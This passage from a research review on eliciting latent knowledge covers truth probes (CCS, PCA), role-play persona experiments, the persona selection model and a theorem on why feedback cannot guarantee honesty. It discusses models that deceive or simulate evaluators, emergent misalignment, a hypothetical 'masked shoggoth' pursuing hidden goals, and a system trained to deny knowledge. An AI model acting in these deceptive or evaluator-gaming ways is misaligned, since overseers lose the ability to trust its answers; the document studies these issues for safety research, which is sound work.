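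Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. None of the CCS probes they trained on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, and PCA classified every company correctly. They suggest that smaller models represent her bias less prominently. But when they asked the models directly, Mistral-7B was right about 96 percent of the companies when Alice was honest and 39 percent when she was not, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 97 to 17 percent.

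On Mistral-7B, the most prominent pattern in the activations gave the right topic while the model was mostly giving Alice's answer. This is some evidence that a correct answer can persist inside a model that is playing a role. But Mistral-7B's accuracy also fell from 98 to 62 percent on the other topics, which Alice answered correctly, so the model may have been partly confused. The task is also very easy, since the topic is in the text. It is less clear that a model would keep track of correct astronomy while playing Aristotle.

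### A prompt that asks for care

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt with one in which a Professor Smith is told to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. On Chinchilla, the methods that use no labels were more accurate with the professor prompt, especially PCA and k-means. A third prompt, which kept the instructions but dropped the professor, also helped, so the improvement didn't depend on naming a character. The differences were less consistent on the other models.

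Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for what the model knows should not depend on how the prompt is worded. A defender of CCS could answer that careful instructions make the model work out more of the truth, so a good probe would have more to detect.

Laurito and colleagues provide some evidence against this defence. They found the TruthfulQA results too variable to interpret and used another set of claims instead, with these results on Mistral-7B:

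| Accuracy on true and false claims | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Model's direct answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The probe trained with labels did equally well on all three prompts, so the information was present each time. The instructions apparently made truth more prominent without adding to what the model had worked out. This is a problem for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) because the researcher has to choose the prompt, and on questions that nobody can answer, no labels exist to show which prompt worked best.

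### An attempt to find political beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues also looked for cases where CCS finds the beliefs of people the prompt does not name. Their companion post describes a set of statements on which mistaken beliefs correlate with political stance. If a probe's errors had matched one stance, that would have suggested the probe had found a partisan's view of the facts. Instead, they got many probes that were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another.

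Farquhar and colleagues say the hypothesis could be wrong, Chinchilla could be too weak to detect the pattern, or their code could have a bug. They also think the probes probably hadn't found any robust direction, and they are sure that what the probes learned on the training statements didn't carry over to the statements used to interpret them. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a probability of about 90 to 95 percent, and one gave it 75 percent. They say these figures are lower than before the experiment. Such high figures must rest mainly on the general argument about simulated agents, since their most direct test didn't support the hypothesis.

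Canavan and colleagues later got clearer results using political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labelled for correctness and for political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked which statements were correct, nearly every method sorted them more by stance than by correctness. A partisan who accepted everything from one side would sort them this way, but so would a probe that only recognised left-wing and right-wing language. The ambiguity about matching words therefore remains on this more realistic dataset.

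### Why there may be very many candidates

The argument also applies to characters other than Alice. Rules stricter than negation, like those for "and" and "or", would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but any reasonably coherent believer, such as Aristotle, would still pass. Like Huben, Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many believers, because information about what various political groups, cultures and famous people think helps a model predict text from the internet.

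Burns had hoped that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, partly because of superposition, which here means that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. (Shanahan and colleagues use the word for the characters that still fit a conversation.) A model could therefore store a huge number of points of view. Some might appear only under a particular prompt, and the model's own knowledge might not appear under every prompt.

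The model might also simulate agents that aren't human. Burns's test with unanswerable questions assumes that the alternative to the model's own belief is the view of a human who doesn't know the answer. But Farquhar and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligent system would probably have a very good model of an aligned one. It might also simulate an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong about the point in question, since imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. Researchers could not use questions whose answers they already know to tell this agent apart from the system itself. So they might find it hard to choose even from a short list of candidates.

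Even if a probe finds accurate opinions, it matters whose they are, because two simulated experts can agree on everything people can check and still make different predictions about something important.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that they have no solid empirical evidence that the features are numerous. They also move quickly from what a model can represent to what it does represent while reading a given sentence. Burns's point about Bill Gates applies here. A model is unlikely to compute a particular character's view unless the prompt calls for that character, so few competing features may be present at once.

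They thought it more than 95 percent likely that CCS would not directly help with aligning AI systems, and put the figure at 70 percent for the wider family of methods that look for consistency without labels. They named three findings that would substantially change their minds:

1. A demonstration, from the workings of the network, that an agent's own knowledge is encoded differently from the knowledge it simulates.
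2. A loss that needs no labels and whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to identify the agent's own knowledge.
3. An objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has found.

The third is close to their main disagreement with Burns and colleagues, who they think have given no evidence that CCS recovers the model's own knowledge. On the first, they find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently, but less likely if a language model is only simulacra.

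### Whether a base model holds only human opinions

All three findings presuppose an agent whose own knowledge a method could find. A commenter on the companion post by Farquhar and colleagues denied that a base model such as Chinchilla contains one. The commenter argued that training makes the model a simulator of the processes by which people produce text, so a probe can find only simulated humans. Further training as an assistant might create something with knowledge of its own, the commenter added. The nearest thing in a base model would be a kind of evidence-weighted average of all human opinion, which the model computes before adjusting for the speaker's biases.

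The commenter is right that training on prediction doesn't mark any character's view as the model's own, but it doesn't follow that the model contains only human opinions. That inference confuses an end with the means to it, the same mistake Levinstein and Herrmann had found in the argument from next-token prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates the difference with research on how a language model predicts a line break. The model represents parts of the problem as helices in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to compare quantities. Training to predict the next token produced this mechanism, but nobody could have inferred it from that objective.

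A model can also predict some text better by tracking things other than opinion. Suppose that everyone in a story agrees with Aristotle that heavier balls fall faster, and then a teacher drops two balls from a window. The model will predict the next sentence better if it knows how balls fall. The commenter could reply that the story's author knows this too, so a human opinion is still enough. That reply works less well for a table of tides, because hardly anyone has an opinion about the height of the water in a particular harbour at four in the morning. A model that had learned something about how tides work would predict the numbers better than one that averaged people's guesses. These examples don't prove that base models represent facts beyond human opinion.

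The comment also makes an implicit concession, because an average that the model computes before it adjusts for the speaker would be a single representation that holds across characters, even if it contained only what people collectively know. It would be little help with questions that no human can answer, which are ELK's main concern, but it would be enough to correct Aristotle. The commenter expected to find it about halfway through the layers. If that is right, a probe in the middle layers should mark "the Sun orbits the Earth" as false while the model plays Aristotle, and the adjustment for his opinion should appear only in later layers.

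## Whether a model's representation of truth survives role play, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* gave the first positive evidence that a model's middle layers can hold the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 34 + 25 = 69 true and 34 + 25 = 59 false. Fine-tuning eight models on each of twelve tasks produced 96 "quirky" models.

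The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, using correct labels. On those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either. Bob's prompts separate the two. Applied to them, probes in the middle layers usually went on giving the correct answer, while those in later layers were less predictable. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 percent. The gap on the hard questions ran from 0.53, for probes that had learned Bob's answers, to 0.87, for probes that had learned the correct ones. (These figures give the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.)

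Contrast-consistent search (CCS) recovered 54 percent in the same test. It recovered only 15 percent when trained as its designers intended, on all the questions, including Bob's.

But Bob is more like a trigger word than a character. He makes one kind of mistake per task, and the same fine-tuning taught each model the correct answers for Alice. A model that has just learned to produce both answers may well compute both every time.

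### Models that play Darwin

In June 2026, researchers ran a test much closer to the Aristotle example. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 15 main personas. Ten are historical figures, including Herodotus, Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they had another AI model write 120 statements of several kinds. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin in a post about the work:

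| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which cover similar topics. If the model's internal representation of truth follows the persona, the model should represent the claim about the aether as truer while it plays Darwin, but not the claim about the Sun.

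To measure this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements of plain fact, outside any role. They then rescaled the probe's score s for each new statement:

calibrated score = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A score of 0 is typical of a plain falsehood and 1 of a plain truth. The lift is how far a statement's score rises after an intervention. The probe scored each statement at its last token. The statement was in a user message, so the model was reading the claim rather than making it. The results did not change significantly when the statement appeared in the model's own reply.

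The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with the smaller Qwen 3 8B as a check. The lightest way to create a persona was to describe it in the prompt. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. The most thorough method, character training, started from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies in character to its usual ones, and finished by training it on the character's descriptions of itself.

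For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a Llama model on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model misbehave broadly. The model gave misaligned answers to 6 percent of open-ended questions on other subjects.

They also tested behaviour. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results on Llama were:

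| Training | Reported probe shift | False claims defended | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With a prompt alone, Llama answered every question about its name, era and occupation in character. But after persona fine-tuning, the persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for truths the persona would also have accepted. The fine-tuning raised the score for false beliefs by only 0.05, so that score must have been about 0.38 beforehand.

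The three probe shifts don't measure quite the same thing. The figure for persona fine-tuning is the rise in the probe's score for the persona's false beliefs. The figure for character training is the rise for such beliefs minus the rise for matched falsehoods that the persona would reject. The character-training figure comes from layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues found that the original probe did not separate true statements from false ones in chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe did work, the figure was 0.201, and persona fine-tuning showed no rise on the same measure. The figure for emergent misalignment concerns different statements, such as denials of the Holocaust and praise for Stalin. Some of these are partly value judgements, which makes a rise in their "truth" harder to interpret.

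A difference in the amount of training doesn't seem to explain the result. Sturgeon and colleagues trained an Ada Lovelace persona and a misaligned Llama model with the same recipe and about 7,000 examples each. The lift was 0.17 for Lovelace and 0.44 for the misaligned model.

### Backing down in character

The fine-tuned Darwin usually backed down when challenged. In one exchange, he asserts that the aether fills all of space. When told that experts disagree, he withdraws the claim but stays in character, replying that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

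This could reflect good acting as much as disbelief, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. However, 65 percent of the time the fine-tuned models defended truths that their personas would accept, which general modesty would not predict. The real Darwin would also have been surer of natural selection than of physics, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. The two kinds of evidence are modestly linked. The models defended about 7 percent of the persona's false beliefs with probe scores one standard deviation below the mean, and 27 percent of those with scores one standard deviation above it.

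Models with emergent misalignment also defended simple falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", at high rates, but the probe scores of such claims on Llama rose by only 0.01. Defending a falsehood under questioning is therefore poor evidence that a model's representation of its truth has changed.

### What the probe was detecting

Farquhar and colleagues had found CCS probes that gave Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether their truth probe was similarly giving Darwin's opinion. They trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would accept from those it would reject, and it was right 95 percent of the time. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.003, so the truth probe was not simply detecting what the persona would say.

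Two random directions in so large a space would also be nearly perpendicular, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the second probe had learned. The probe may have learned to detect statements that sound like superseded theories, regardless of who is supposed to believe them. A better argument is that the persona's false beliefs still scored far below the truths. For character training, Sturgeon and colleagues also removed the second probe's direction from the activations, and 61 percent of the shift on Llama remained.

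Role play lowered the original probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for the persona's false beliefs. In Llama, part of this effect did not depend on the particular persona. About three quarters of it remained when Sturgeon and colleagues filled the prompt with biographical facts about other people. In Qwen, facts about other people had no such effect.

Prompts and persona fine-tuning also did not make truths that the persona would have rejected, such as continental drift, look significantly less true than other truths. Character training did make them look significantly less true on Llama, and it raised the rate at which the model denied modern facts by 37.5 percentage points.

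Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The starting score of about 0.38 fits that worry, since a once-respected theory sounds more plausible than a false claim about a capital city. But a claim about the aether is more likely in a conversation with Darwin, so if the probe tracked only likelihood, the score should have risen more than it did.

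It seems that a prompt or light fine-tuning can change what a model says while leaving most of its distinction between true and false intact. This counts against the idea that the activations represent only what the current speaker accepts as true. It is also a step towards what Farquhar and colleagues said would change their minds, although they wanted to see it in the workings of the network.

It remains open whether the distinction the probes detect between true and false is the model's own. The probes were trained on statements with agreed answers, where a model's own view matches the consensus of educated people. They could therefore be detecting what Burns called "what a human would say", for a well-informed human in 2026. Having a model play Darwin can't separate the two, because educated people today also reject the aether. Both of the main models had also been through post-training,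 so the view that survived the role play may have been that of the Assistant, the character who was playing Darwin. Shanahan and colleagues had left fine-tuned models out of their argument, so these results don't directly test it.

### Whose beliefs after post-training

In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic named and defended a view on which the Assistant is the natural candidate. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, training on text teaches a network to simulate many personas, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. Each training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is:

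P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(examples | persona)

If a model is a mixture of personas, as Burns describes it, post-training changes how much weight each persona gets. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way. Bad medical advice is more likely to come from someone malicious or sarcastic than from a careful doctor, so training on it gives more weight to malicious and sarcastic personas, and the model behaves badly on unrelated subjects too. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers attribute beliefs to characters in a novel.

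Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning directs a model to a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment gives it a different worldview. Under the persona selection model, the same results could also mean that the Assistant is playing Darwin as a part, while training on bad advice changes the Assistant itself. If so, the probes may have been tracking the Assistant's opinions in both cases. This reading is speculative, and the misaligned Llama model still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

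Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has goals of its own, plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so. At the other extreme is the "operating system" view, in which the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.

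These views are about goals, but they matter for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) too. If there is a shoggoth, even a sincere Assistant could leave out what the shoggoth knows. If the network is only an engine, there is no agent behind the characters, but the engine may still hold information that the current character lacks. Marks and colleagues give an intermediate example, in which a network can simulate one persona who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the system to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a liar, or it might switch to the less informed persona whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no persona is lying, so a search for a lying character would find nothing even though the information is still in the weights.

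There is some evidence against both extremes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Marks and colleagues see few signs of coherent goals in such text, which counts against a strong shoggoth view.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a message in which a user promised it a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if the coin landed tails. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. One explanation is that the Assistant's traits carry over into text the model writes for other speakers. The Assistant's opinions might carry over too, in which case a probe could detect them while the model writes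 Darwin's lines, even if the network had no view of its own.

### Playing a role and realising it

Dung and Thormann (2026) observe that researchers use "role play" in several ways that may contradict one another. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers starts from "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really believes anything. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this standard is very easy to meet, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its users.

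Chalmers also helped to clarify how playing a role differs from realising it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. An actor who plays Darwin on stage keeps their own opinions and acts on them after the show. If the role replaced all of the actor's dispositions, so that no other views affected their behaviour, it would be odd to call it a performance. By this standard, models prompted or lightly fine-tuned to be Darwin seem to be performing. Character training looks more like realisation, because it changed both the probe's outputs and the model's answers about modern facts. The ordinary Assistant might be a fully realised role, but the experiment doesn't test that because it always starts from the Assistant.

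Chalmers also argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Darwin and the Assistant, in separate conversations, are then two quasi-agents, and they can disagree about the aether without either lying. If a probe finds the same verdict in both conversations, it is less clear what it has detected, because the verdict belongs to the network they share, and on his account the network doesn't have the quasi-beliefs.

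### What feedback cannot guarantee

Probes matter partly because training on a system's answers can't guarantee honesty, even when a system has clear beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this in June 2026. They describe the world as a causal diagram, a kind of Bayes net, and give the AI system a diagram of its own to represent its beliefs. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

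P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o)

Here P_A is probability according to the system's own diagram, and o is what the system observes. An honest answer is therefore the system's best guess, which may be wrong. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest when he repeats the linesman's call.

Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer marks its answers and makes no mistakes on the training examples, but would miss subtle faults in some other code. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that, like ELK's human simulator, only predicts what the engineer would say. It gets the same full marks in training as an honest system. If the training procedure doesn't favor one over the other, it may produce either. No amount of perfect feedback on the same kinds of example rules out the simulator.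 If the engineer makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then under further technical conditions, every system that earns the best possible marks in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.

The theorem about perfect feedback shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. It also assumes that training doesn't favour any system over others that are equally successful, which isn't true of real training. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse mechanisms that a network already has, and Christiano had hoped that reporting the truth would be simpler than simulating a human. Reuse or simplicity might favour honesty, but neither guarantees it. The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a system's internal workings to future research.

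They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. Most importantly, they take each system's beliefs as given, as a single diagram. When a language model plays Aristotle, there are at least two candidates, Aristotle's diagram and the Assistant's. "The Sun orbits the Earth" is an honest answer according to the first and a dishonest one according to the second, and the definition of honesty doesn't specify which diagram is the model's own.
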